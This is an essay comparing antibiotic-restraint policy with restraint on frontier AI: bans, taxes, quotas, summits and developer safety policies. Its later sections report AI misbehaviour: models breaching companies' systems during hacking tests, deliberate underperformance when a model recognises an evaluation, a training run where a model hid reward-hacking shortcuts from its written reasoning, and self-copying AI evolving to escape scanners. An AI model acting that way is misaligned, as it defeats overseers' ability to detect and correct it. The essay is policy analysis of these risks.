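Even when a ban reduces resistance, patients may not benefit. After Germany banned avoparcin, the share of healthy people carrying enterococci resistant to vancomycin's class of antibiotics fell from 13 percent in 1994 to 4 percent in 1997, according to *Current Insights Regarding the Role of Farm Animals*. The ban had no visible effect on human infections, which came from different strains.

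### Legal force and the number of decision makers

Europe's bans on antibiotic growth promoters are the best evidence that legal force helps restraints hold. The practice has been illegal throughout the EU since 2006, while about a fifth of the World Organisation for Animal Health's members still report it. But *Antimicrobial resistance in humans, livestock and the wider environment* found no consistent fall in European antibiotic consumption after the ban, because farmers compensated by using more antibiotics for other purposes.

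The American label changes are the strongest evidence against this explanation, because sales fell by a third in a year after companies agreed to a request they could legally have refused. Still, the FDA could have started proceedings against any company that refused, and once the labels changed, every farmer had to follow them by law. This evidence suggests that a legal ban can end a particular practice but is not enough on its own to reduce total use.

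Having few decision makers speeds up a decision they already want, but it doesn't give them a reason to want it. China's colistin ban makes the best case for small numbers. One ministry cancelled the approval, and a handful of manufacturers had to comply. New antibiotics are a counterexample. The G7 countries and the EU could pay for them between them, but the American share is about half, and Congress has considered the PASTEUR Act since 2020 without passing it. When so few governments pay, each large one can hold up the whole scheme. The FDA was also a single agency when it left its 1977 proposals on hold.

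### Private benefits and substitutes

Hospitals are the best example of actors that benefit from their own restraint. *The Global Epidemiology of Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that hospital stewardship programmes can pay for themselves within one to two years.

Some farmers also profit from using fewer antibiotics. *Economics of antimicrobial resistance in livestock* (Afonso, Babo Martins and colleagues, 2025) cites a Belgian study in which pig farms that used vaccines and better hygiene to reduce antibiotic use earned €2.67 more per pig a year. American feedlots, by contrast, would lose a median of $66 per animal if they treated only sick cattle and $96 if they gave up antibiotics altogether, compared with unrestricted use.

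Denmark's ban has held for more than 25 years without a private gain of this kind. Farmers paid about 1 percent more to produce a pig, mostly for the benefit of other people. A law can therefore make up for a missing private benefit, at least when the cost is small.

Cheap substitutes also make restraint easier. Chinese farmers could replace colistin with other growth promoters in 2017. Better management may be a sufficient substitute on well-run modern farms, where *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* describes the benefit of growth promoters as small or negligible. But restraint has often failed even where no substitute is needed. Patients with colds don't need antibiotics, and leaving them out costs nothing, but doctors still prescribe them and pharmacies still sell them.

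A substitute that is itself an antibiotic can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. After Denmark's bans, prescribed use rose, though by less than growth-promoter use fell. In the United States, allowing preventive uses made the label changes easier to accept but limited what the changes achieved.

### Alarm and administrative capacity

The discovery of mcr-1 led China to ban colistin in feed within about eighteen months. Afonso and colleagues trace the Dutch reduction targets to a political crisis in 2009 over resistant bacteria in poultry. But every government could read about mcr-1, and in WOAH's 2025 survey eight countries still reported feeding colistin to animals for growth. Triggers are also easy to pick out afterwards. Anderson had strong evidence of resistant *Salmonella* by 1965, but British ministers acted only after the infant deaths of 1967.

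The national plans are the best evidence for the administrative capacity explanation, because many governments wrote a plan but lacked the staff, laboratories or money to carry it out. Weak control over sales adds to the problem on farms. Acosta, Nicolli and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing livestock antimicrobial use as a global public good*, point out that rules for licensed sellers and vets have limited effect where farmers buy drugs through informal channels. The United States is the clearest counterexample. It had the scientists, inspectors and legal powers it needed, but for 40 years after the FDA proposed a ban, it still let farmers use penicillin to make animals grow faster.

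Eight cases are too few to show which of six explanations matters most, especially when several apply at once. China, for example, had few decision makers, patients of its own to protect, a cheap substitute and an alarming discovery. Still, whether an actor benefits seems to be the best predictor of whether it will act without waiting for others. This explanation fits hospitals, China and Britain's unilateral decision to pay for new antibiotics.

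Measurement probably matters as much as any of the six. Denmark and the Netherlands made some of the largest cuts in antibiotic use after they began comparing individual farms. Afonso and colleagues put the reduction in antibiotic use on Danish pig farms at about 47 percent between 2009 and 2019, the decade in which the yellow cards began. Farms knew the limit, officials could see who had exceeded it, and penalties followed if nothing changed.

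### Taxes and tradable quotas

Most of these attempts relied on bans, advice or promises. Weldon, Liddell and Outterson (2025), in *Policy Options for Antimicrobial Resistance*, looked for alternatives in 12 frameworks of environmental governance and proposed nine strategies. These include partnerships with companies that have to meet performance targets, and agreements that give those who provide access to a resource a share of the benefits. Some of the ideas resemble existing policies. For example, the public investment they borrow from water management resembles the investment Britain's Fleming Fund made in laboratories. Others, such as taxes and tradable quotas, are much less familiar in antibiotic policy.

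A Pigouvian tax charges users for the harm they cause others. Denmark has had a version for veterinary antimicrobials since 2013. *Addressing Antimicrobial Resistance* gives the rates as 0.8 percent for narrow-spectrum penicillins, 5.5 percent for most other veterinary antimicrobials and 10.8 percent for those most important for treating people. Belgium has charged €1.75 per kilogram of active ingredient since 2014, and 50 percent more for the most important drugs. According to *Incorporating Sales Value into Weight-Based Veterinary Antimicrobial Use Surveillance*, the Danish veterinary authority does not think Denmark's taxes changed how farmers use antibiotics, and a Belgian review concluded that Belgium's were probably too low to matter.

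That study's Japanese sales data suggest why. A 1 percent higher price went with about 0.25 percent lower sales of third-generation cephalosporins, which doctors also need, and about 1.5 percent lower sales of tetracyclines. At those rates, Denmark's highest tax would cut use of these cephalosporins by less than 3 percent, while its 5.5 percent tax on tetracyclines would cut their use by about 8 percent. These are correlations from one country, so they may not predict how Danish farmers respond.

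*Taxation of veterinary antibiotics to reduce antimicrobial resistance* (Morgan, Moran and Van Boeckel, 2023) models a much higher tax of 50 percent. It assumes that vets switch partly to other antibiotics when a first-line drug becomes more expensive. Under its main assumptions, taxing only the first-line drug at this rate cuts that drug's use by 75 percent, raises use of the second-line drug by 50 percent and raises use of the last-line drug by 25 percent. If vets had used the three equally before the tax, total use would not change, but more of it would be the last-line drug, which doctors most want to protect.

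A better design sets the tax rate for each drug according to how much resistance there is to it. In the model, these taxes performed about as well as bans, though bans more often reduced resistance the most. The taxes would also raise about $1.3 billion a year worldwide, roughly thirteen times the $100 million that governments set as a goal at the UN in 2024.

Tradable quotas fix the total amount used instead of the price. Suppose two farms each use 100 kilograms of antibiotics and the government gives each permits for 70. Cutting back costs the first farm €5 per kilogram and the second €20. If both cut 30 kilograms, they spend €750 between them. If the first cuts 60 and sells its spare permits to the second, total use is the same and the cuts cost €300.

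Such a market needs reliable records for every farm. *Antimicrobial Policies in United States Beef Production* notes that estimates of American antimicrobial sales exist only at the national level. CIDRAP News' *Experts suggest regulatory caps, user fees to cut animal antibiotics* (2017) reports that when researchers proposed a cap on farm antibiotics that year, the vet Gail Hansen objected that they had not really considered how to carry it out. A permit scheme must also let farmers treat sick flocks after the year's permits run out.

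An international quota is further off. *From discovery to preparedness* proposes a "Global Efficacy Budget", a negotiated allowance for antibiotic use in people and animals, but only as a concept. Governments would first have to agree on each country's share, which they avoided doing in both UN declarations.

### Selection and the missing comparison

Most of this record covers well-known policies in countries with good data. Emdin and colleagues found no evaluations from WHO's African, Eastern Mediterranean or South-East Asia regions, and left out schemes run by industry alone. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

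The choice of cases can make the record look worse as well as better. In 2024 American sales of medically important farm antibiotics rose 16 percent and EU sales rose 5 percent. But Canadian sales per kilogram of animal fell 5 percent that year and were 19 percent below their 2018 level, according to the Government of Canada's *2024 Veterinary Antimicrobial Sales Highlights Report*. The European Medicines Agency's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* also warns that stockpiling or disease outbreaks could explain a temporary rise in sales.

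It is harder still to know what would have happened without these efforts. Of the 40 studies that Emdin and colleagues reviewed, 37 compared conditions before and after a policy with no control group. One of the few controlled studies looked at a Chinese pilot programme on chicken farms. Resistance to three drugs was lower on the participating farms than on the others, but resistance to some other drugs did not differ significantly.

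A before-and-after comparison can understate success when farming is growing. *Antibiotic Resistance in the Food Chain* reports that Danish farmers halved the antibiotics they used per kilogram of pig between 1992 and 2008, but total use fell by only about a quarter because pig production rose 47 percent. If farmers had kept using antibiotics at the 1992 rate, they would have used twice as much in 2008 as they did. In China, the comparison may overstate the success of the colistin ban, because resistance was already near its peak when the ban began.

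## Where restraint on AI resembles restraint on antibiotics, and where it differs

The most direct comparison of the two problems comes from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. In April 2023, Stewart compared early efforts to prevent antibiotic resistance with efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The comparison uses five features from Katja Grace's 2015 analysis of how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons.

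| Feature | Antibiotic resistance in the 1940s | AI, as Stewart saw it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings began at least 20 years before the problem became urgent | The first Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, took place 16 years earlier |
| Novelty | New to medicine, but scientists could study the bacteria | More novel, with no superhuman intelligence to study |
| Scientific concern | Experts agreed that the problem was real | In a 2022 survey, 18% of machine learning experts thought that aligning AI with human aims was not a real or important problem |
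| Complexity of prediction | Several smaller predictions, each fairly easy for an expert | More complex, and based on less established theory |
| Feedback | Fast in the laboratory, slow for policy | Much worse |

Even the easier predictions could be wrong. One doctor wrote in 1944 that penicillin seemed less likely to cause resistance than older drugs, because patients could not easily treat themselves with it. Fleming correctly expected companies to develop a form that people could swallow.

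Some of what Stewart wrote about AI is now out of date, because current systems can fail in serious and instructive ways, and researchers no longer have to rely so heavily on theory. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a hacking test. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the testing firm Irregular had told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. These breaches are the kind of early feedback that Stewart thought was scarce, but Irregular considered them a single issue, so they are not four independent signs that AI is hard to contain.

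The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what experts think now. Twenty years have passed since the first Singularity Summit, about as many as passed between Fleming's warning and the late 1960s, which is when Stewart thinks resistance became urgent.

Stewart's observations about politics have held up better. A warning persuaded Parliament to restrict penicillin in 1947, but six years later Parliament allowed a profitable new use, in animal feed. Stewart leaves open whether legislators judged the risk correctly, predicted poorly or put short-term profit first.

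### A few developers with a lot to lose

Billions of people use antibiotics, but only a few companies build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), which should make agreement easier. In Weldon and colleagues' weakest-link game, each of 194 governments had to be about 99.6 percent sure that each of the others would join before it was worth joining itself. With three developers and the same payoffs, each would need to be only about 71 percent sure of each of the other two.

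However, the payoffs may be closer to those of the commons dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows how much one release can matter. In September 2026 Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's latest model in its smaller Flash class had scored 41, and its previous larger model 30. If Google had held the new model back, it would have trailed OpenAI by at least 12 points. By comparison, a Danish pig farmer who gave up growth promoters faced about 1 percent higher costs.

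The payoffs also depend on what developers believe about the danger. A developer that thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe has a reason to hold back if rivals do the same, because the catastrophe would harm its staff and customers too. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees restraint mainly as the loss of its lead. In the case of antibiotics, scientists argued for decades about how much their use on farms harmed people, but they did not doubt that resistance existed.

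The advantage of having few parties to regulate also disappears if a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Thousands of people can then modify it, and a rule has to reach all of them, much as antibiotic rules have to reach farmers and pharmacies.

### Proven benefits and unknown ones

A doctor who withholds an antibiotic knows roughly what the patient might lose, because the drug has a long record. Delaying a new AI model takes nothing away from existing users, but nobody knows how much good the model would have done. Limits on how people use existing models are closer to antibiotic stewardship.

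People who disagree about AI therefore also disagree about precaution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Because some experts think AI could destroy human society, the paper calls for governments to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

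In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the precautionary principle gives too little weight to the benefits people forgo. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries also suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. But he accepts that if the experts who expect a catastrophe are right, even enormous benefits would not justify the risk.

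The EU's ban on growth promoters largely avoided this dispute because farmers could raise healthy animals without the drugs at little extra cost. Nobody has shown that the world could give up more capable AI with so little loss. A restriction on one dangerous and dispensable feature of AI would resemble the ban more closely than a general halt would.

### Speed, reversibility and checking

Antibiotics gradually become less effective as many people use them, whereas AI models do not wear out with use. The main fear with AI is that one system could cause great harm before anyone can respond. The Swann report came 16 years after Britain allowed antibiotics in animal feed. Stewart thinks such slow feedback was enough to avoid the worst case because resistance developed slowly. The same delay could be disastrous if AI caused sudden harm.

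A sudden harm would be harder to ignore than a gradual one. British ministers acted on farm antibiotics only after the Middlesbrough deaths. But waiting for a comparable shock from AI makes sense only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

Resistance can also recede. The colistin resistance gene mcr-1 became much less common in China after the country banned colistin in animal feed. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released. Many resistant bacteria are at a disadvantage when the antibiotic is absent, whereas a stored copy of a model has no such disadvantage and can last indefinitely.

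Restraint can usually be reversed in both cases. A government can lift a ban, and a developer can release a delayed model, although it may have lost customers in the meantime.

Checking a few AI developers should be easier than checking millions of farms. But AI researchers have to worry that a model will recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which isn't a concern when testing bacteria for resistance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this problem in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The four companies that Irregular warned in July published their accounts separately, and Google published last, in September. Governments that grade their own national action plans on antibiotic resistance can also choose what to disclose.

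### Whether AI could evolve resistance to control

These comparisons are between AI developers and farmers or doctors. In an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels instead compare AI itself to bacteria. Such systems would make copies that inherit variations, and the variants that spread best would become more common.

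The paper's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce in an open environment and people gradually lose control over which ones spread. Even very simple digital organisms have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception under such conditions.

Controls on such systems could fail the way antibiotics do. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains the argument that any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it. Suppose 10,000 self-copying programs are spreading online, and 100 of them can disguise themselves. A scanner removes 99 percent of the ordinary programs but only half of the disguised ones, leaving 99 ordinary and 50 disguised, so the disguised share rises from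 1 percent to about a third. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 and the scanner runs again, about 96 percent of those left can disguise themselves.

AI might also adapt faster than bacteria. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from other species. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly predict what ability it needs, then find and add the code. Müller and colleagues also think AI is harder to domesticate than animals. Breeders mostly selected animals for traits that had no effect on human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. They conclude that people need "absolute and complete" control over AI's reproduction, a standard that no antibiotic policy has come close to meeting.

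Boudry thinks they overstate how near this danger is. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that people domesticate AI by selecting for traits they want, such as obedience. Boudry applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and published a shorter version of his argument in *PNAS* in July. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem. But people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. Boudry also denies that having many developers and users amounts to natural selection. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and the results were still domesticated.

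In their reply, Müller and colleagues point out that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but think such abilities could allow evolution to begin.

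Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but misjudging a puppy gave them only one bad dog, and a developer may run millions of copies of a model it has misjudged. Domestication also offers little protection against people who want a dangerous system. Boudry accepts that criminals could breed AI for attacks and attributes the harm to their intentions, but governments would still have to prevent it.

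The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry thinks AI will probably start reproducing in the wild, and that it would then be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The record on antibiotics is less comforting than he implies, because resistance directly causes more than a million deaths a year even though neither bacteria nor medicine has won that arms race.

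Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Like the ban on growth promoters, it would give up one dispensable use and leave the rest of the technology alone. But regulators would need to know which systems it covered. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

- whether a system can create new copies of itself
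- whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist in later versions
- what produces those changes
- what makes some versions more successful than others
- what access the system has to outside tools and computers

One proposal for restraint on AI would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and ban systems from acquiring cloud computing power on their own. An inspector could check for breaches of that ban, whereas the UN's promise of a "meaningful" reduction in farm antibiotics is too vague to check.

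### Training that hid shortcuts

Selection by people works as intended only if they can see the trait they are selecting. In October 2026 Google described a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning by training on it directly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, the model used 61 percent fewer words associated with shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

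Anyone who judged this model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any Google product, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But it shows that a control can make unwanted behaviour harder to detect without reducing it.

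The American label changes had a similar effect on farm data. Recorded sales for growth promotion fell to zero, but many of the same products stayed on the market.

As a precaution, AI developers can leave a model's written reasoning out of training so that it remains a useful signal. Hospitals similarly hold back their last-resort antibiotics, because heavier use makes these drugs less reliable later.

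Developers can still reduce bad behaviour by other means. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That supports Boudry's view that developers select against such behaviour, but only if the tests also caught cheating that the models did not mention.

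Bacteria do not plan, and their mutations arise by chance. The change in Google's model did not require a plan either, but a more capable AI system might work out how a control operates and prepare a way around it. The control could then fail the first time it mattered, without the generations of trial and error that bacteria need. Boudry doubts that current systems have goals of their own that would lead them to try this.

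### How far to trust the analogy

David Manheim thinks comparisons between AI and biological dangers mislead more often than they help, as he writes in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Germs attack bodies, which change little and which scientists understand increasingly well. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy or politics, few of which were designed to withstand it. Health agencies also have money, experience and established rules for reporting disease and handling germs safely. Manheim found no comparable standards for AI, and nobody clearly responsible for receiving incident reports.

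Governments have since adopted some rules for AI, which weakens that contrast. The contrast was always weaker for antibiotic resistance than for pandemics. Many countries, for example, still publish no figures on farm antibiotics. In this respect antibiotic policy is a better comparison for AI than the control of dangerous germs, because antibiotic policy, like AI policy, has had to rely on voluntary promises and poor data.

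Manheim accepts that comparisons can still be useful for analysis if people keep the differences in mind. A commenter on the essay objected to weighing all the similarities against all the differences. Two people may have nearly identical hearts and very different tastes in films, so whether they are alike depends on the question. The spread of mcr-1 is therefore relevant to AI only if AI systems copy themselves and compete. The behaviour of drug companies, which gave up a label claim and kept selling the same products, is already relevant because AI developers also respond to rules and profits.

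## What the antibiotic record predicts for agreements on AI

The antibiotic record suggests six predictions about agreements on AI, but a single precedent is weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to reason from very few cases, gives a rough idea of how weak. If something has happened in *s* of *n* comparable cases, the rule puts the chance of its happening in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One case that went as predicted therefore raises the chance from 50 percent, the figure with no cases, to 67 percent. Antibiotics would raise confidence in a prediction by that much only if AI were a fully comparable case, which it isn't.

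It is also easy to fit a prediction to past events. The AI evidence from 2025 and 2026 can make a prediction more or less plausible, but only later events can test it.

| Prediction | Antibiotic case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations win wide support while money and action lag | WHO's 2015 plan, the UN declarations | By the end of 2028, most signatories of an AI declaration have funded and kept a measurable promise |
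| 2. Voluntary limits weaken when competition or demand shifts | "No antibiotics ever" chicken | A leading developer keeps a costly limit for several years while a rival ignores it |
| 3. A specific, alarming finding brings faster restraint than a general warning | China's colistin ban | General warnings lead to binding limits sooner than specific findings do |
| 4. Activity moves to less restricted places, and large markets respond at the border | Chinese colistin exports, Europe's import rule | A costly limit in one large market moves no AI work elsewhere, and that market sets no conditions on trade |
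| 5. Self-reporting flatters | Governments' grades for their own national plans | Outside reviewers with full access find that developers overstate risks as often as they understate them |
| 6. Restraint fails where nobody pays for it | The market for new antibiotics | A developer holds back a profitable model for a year without a law, a payment or a matching promise from rivals |

### Summits and the UN panel

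At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to limit it. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi.

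In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) expected a trade-off of this kind. They thought a central AI body would probably have to restrict its membership to have any force, or give up force to attract members. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, although it later left anyway.

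The UN has moved faster on AI than it did on antibiotics. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The antibiotic panel launched in December 2026 with no experts, seven years after a UN group had recommended it. However, the AI panel can only advise. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that such a body would have little research to draw on and would struggle to keep politics out of its work. The American vote suggests that politics is already a problem for the panel.

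The best evidence against the first prediction comes from the companies' voluntary safety policies, which became a foundation for state laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The national plans on antibiotic resistance led to no comparable law. The prediction about money is harder to check because the summit declarations did not set a contribution for each country.

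### Changes to developers' safety policies

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced the automatic pause with more flexible responses, partly because of competition. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

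The policy also contains an argument against pausing alone, which PC Gamer quotes. According to the policy, if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. A chicken company that kept the "no antibiotics ever" standard after its rivals had dropped it could have made a similar case for dropping it too. The argument may be correct, but any developer can use it at any time, so a promise that allows for it offers little assurance.

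*AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a review by The AI Downside, a website critical of the industry, reports that OpenAI added a clause letting it lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Neither company gave up its policy altogether. Tyson kept a narrower promise, and Anthropic kept the parts it could carry out whatever its rivals did, such as regular risk reports and outside reviews.

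OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 counts against the prediction. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cybersecurity researchers had rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI then said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. It accepted a real disadvantage at a time of intense competition. But Tyson kept its promise for about six years before weakening it, so a limit that has lasted a few months is not yet strong evidence.

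Anthropic's change of policy also doesn't show that the company would refuse to pause if others did. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, as a conditional contributor would. Rivals would have to agree before anyone could tell whether Anthropic would follow through.

### The cryptography findings

Warnings about AI and hacking were common in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an open letter from the following month whose signatories predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks but did not identify one flaw that everyone could fix.

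The finding announced in December was much more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. Both companies had planned to switch to newer encryption several years from now, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

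A specific discovery was followed by a specific response, as with colistin in China. But in both cases other conditions also favoured quick action. China had patients who needed colistin and farmers who could use other growth promoters. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own systems to protect, and replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist. We cannot tell from two such cases how much the alarm contributed.

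The companies' response was also narrow, as was China's first response. The companies limited publication and some uses of their models, but they kept building models that can find such flaws. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Scientists anywhere could check their own samples for mcr-1, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. They have good reason, since publication could help attackers. Most organisations therefore have to act on trust, and official statements have not made that easier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat". On the same day, a joint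 statement by three federal bodies, including that agency, found no immediate and widespread threat.

The companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot compare their response time with China's eighteen months. If the companies miss their mid-2027 deadline, the finding will have led to less action than it seemed to.

### Open-weight models and chips abroad

A limit on frontier AI in one country would give developers elsewhere a chance to catch up. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If American developers paused for six months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Americans would go from about three months ahead to about three months behind. Chinese developers might slow down if part of their progress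 comes from learning from American models, but an American government could not count on that.

Governments already use trade controls to respond to leakage. When earlier rules restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China, Chinese developers rented them in other countries instead. This is clear evidence of leakage, clearer than most of the evidence on farm antibiotics. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

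The American chip rule has a different purpose from Europe's meat rule. Europe holds foreign farmers who sell there to a ban that its own farmers already follow, whereas the United States is not asking Chinese developers to meet a safety standard that American developers already meet. The chip rule shows that a large market can control a key input across borders, but it is poor evidence that a government would use this power to spread restraint.

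Foreign governments will also be slower to believe that a rule is justified when it benefits its supporters commercially, even when it is. European farmers gained when Brazil lost access to the market. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage.

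### Anthropic's report and METR's review

When experts assessed poorer countries' antibiotic policies, they found far fewer monitoring systems than governments had reported. AI developers also assess themselves. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of how well they could work on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, found that Anthropic had based its judgment of the risk mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

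The most useful comparison concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly account for the difference.

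In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

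The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The public wording put the company on the safer side of its own threshold and left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Early in November the company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing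 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

This discrepancy is much smaller than the one between governments and experts on antibiotic monitoring. Anthropic has also published unflattering information. The cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that the August report raised the company's rating of one misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

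Outside review helps, but the developer still controls what the public can see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Anthropic could also have vetoed an earlier review of its misalignment risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

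Governments can also hinder outside checks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The administration later withdrew the request.

All this evidence comes from one unusually open company. A developer that admits no outside reviewers may give a more flattering account of itself, but there would be no outside account to compare it with.

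### Who would pay for holding a model back

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month more than the previous one. Holding it back for six months would cost the developer $6 billion, sixty times the $100 million that governments set as their goal for international work on antibiotic resistance. If the delay prevents a disaster, almost everyone benefits, but nobody compensates the developer.

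Britain pays yearly fees for antibiotics so that they can be kept in reserve. Governments could similarly pay AI developers to withhold dangerous models, but this would be hard to do. Before the health service pays for an antibiotic, its experts can judge the drug by its trial results. A government paying a developer not to release a model would have to estimate both the danger and the lost profit, mostly from the developer's own figures. Developers would gain from exaggerating the danger, and might even build risky models to be paid for withholding them. The payment would also achieve little if a rival released a similar model the next month.

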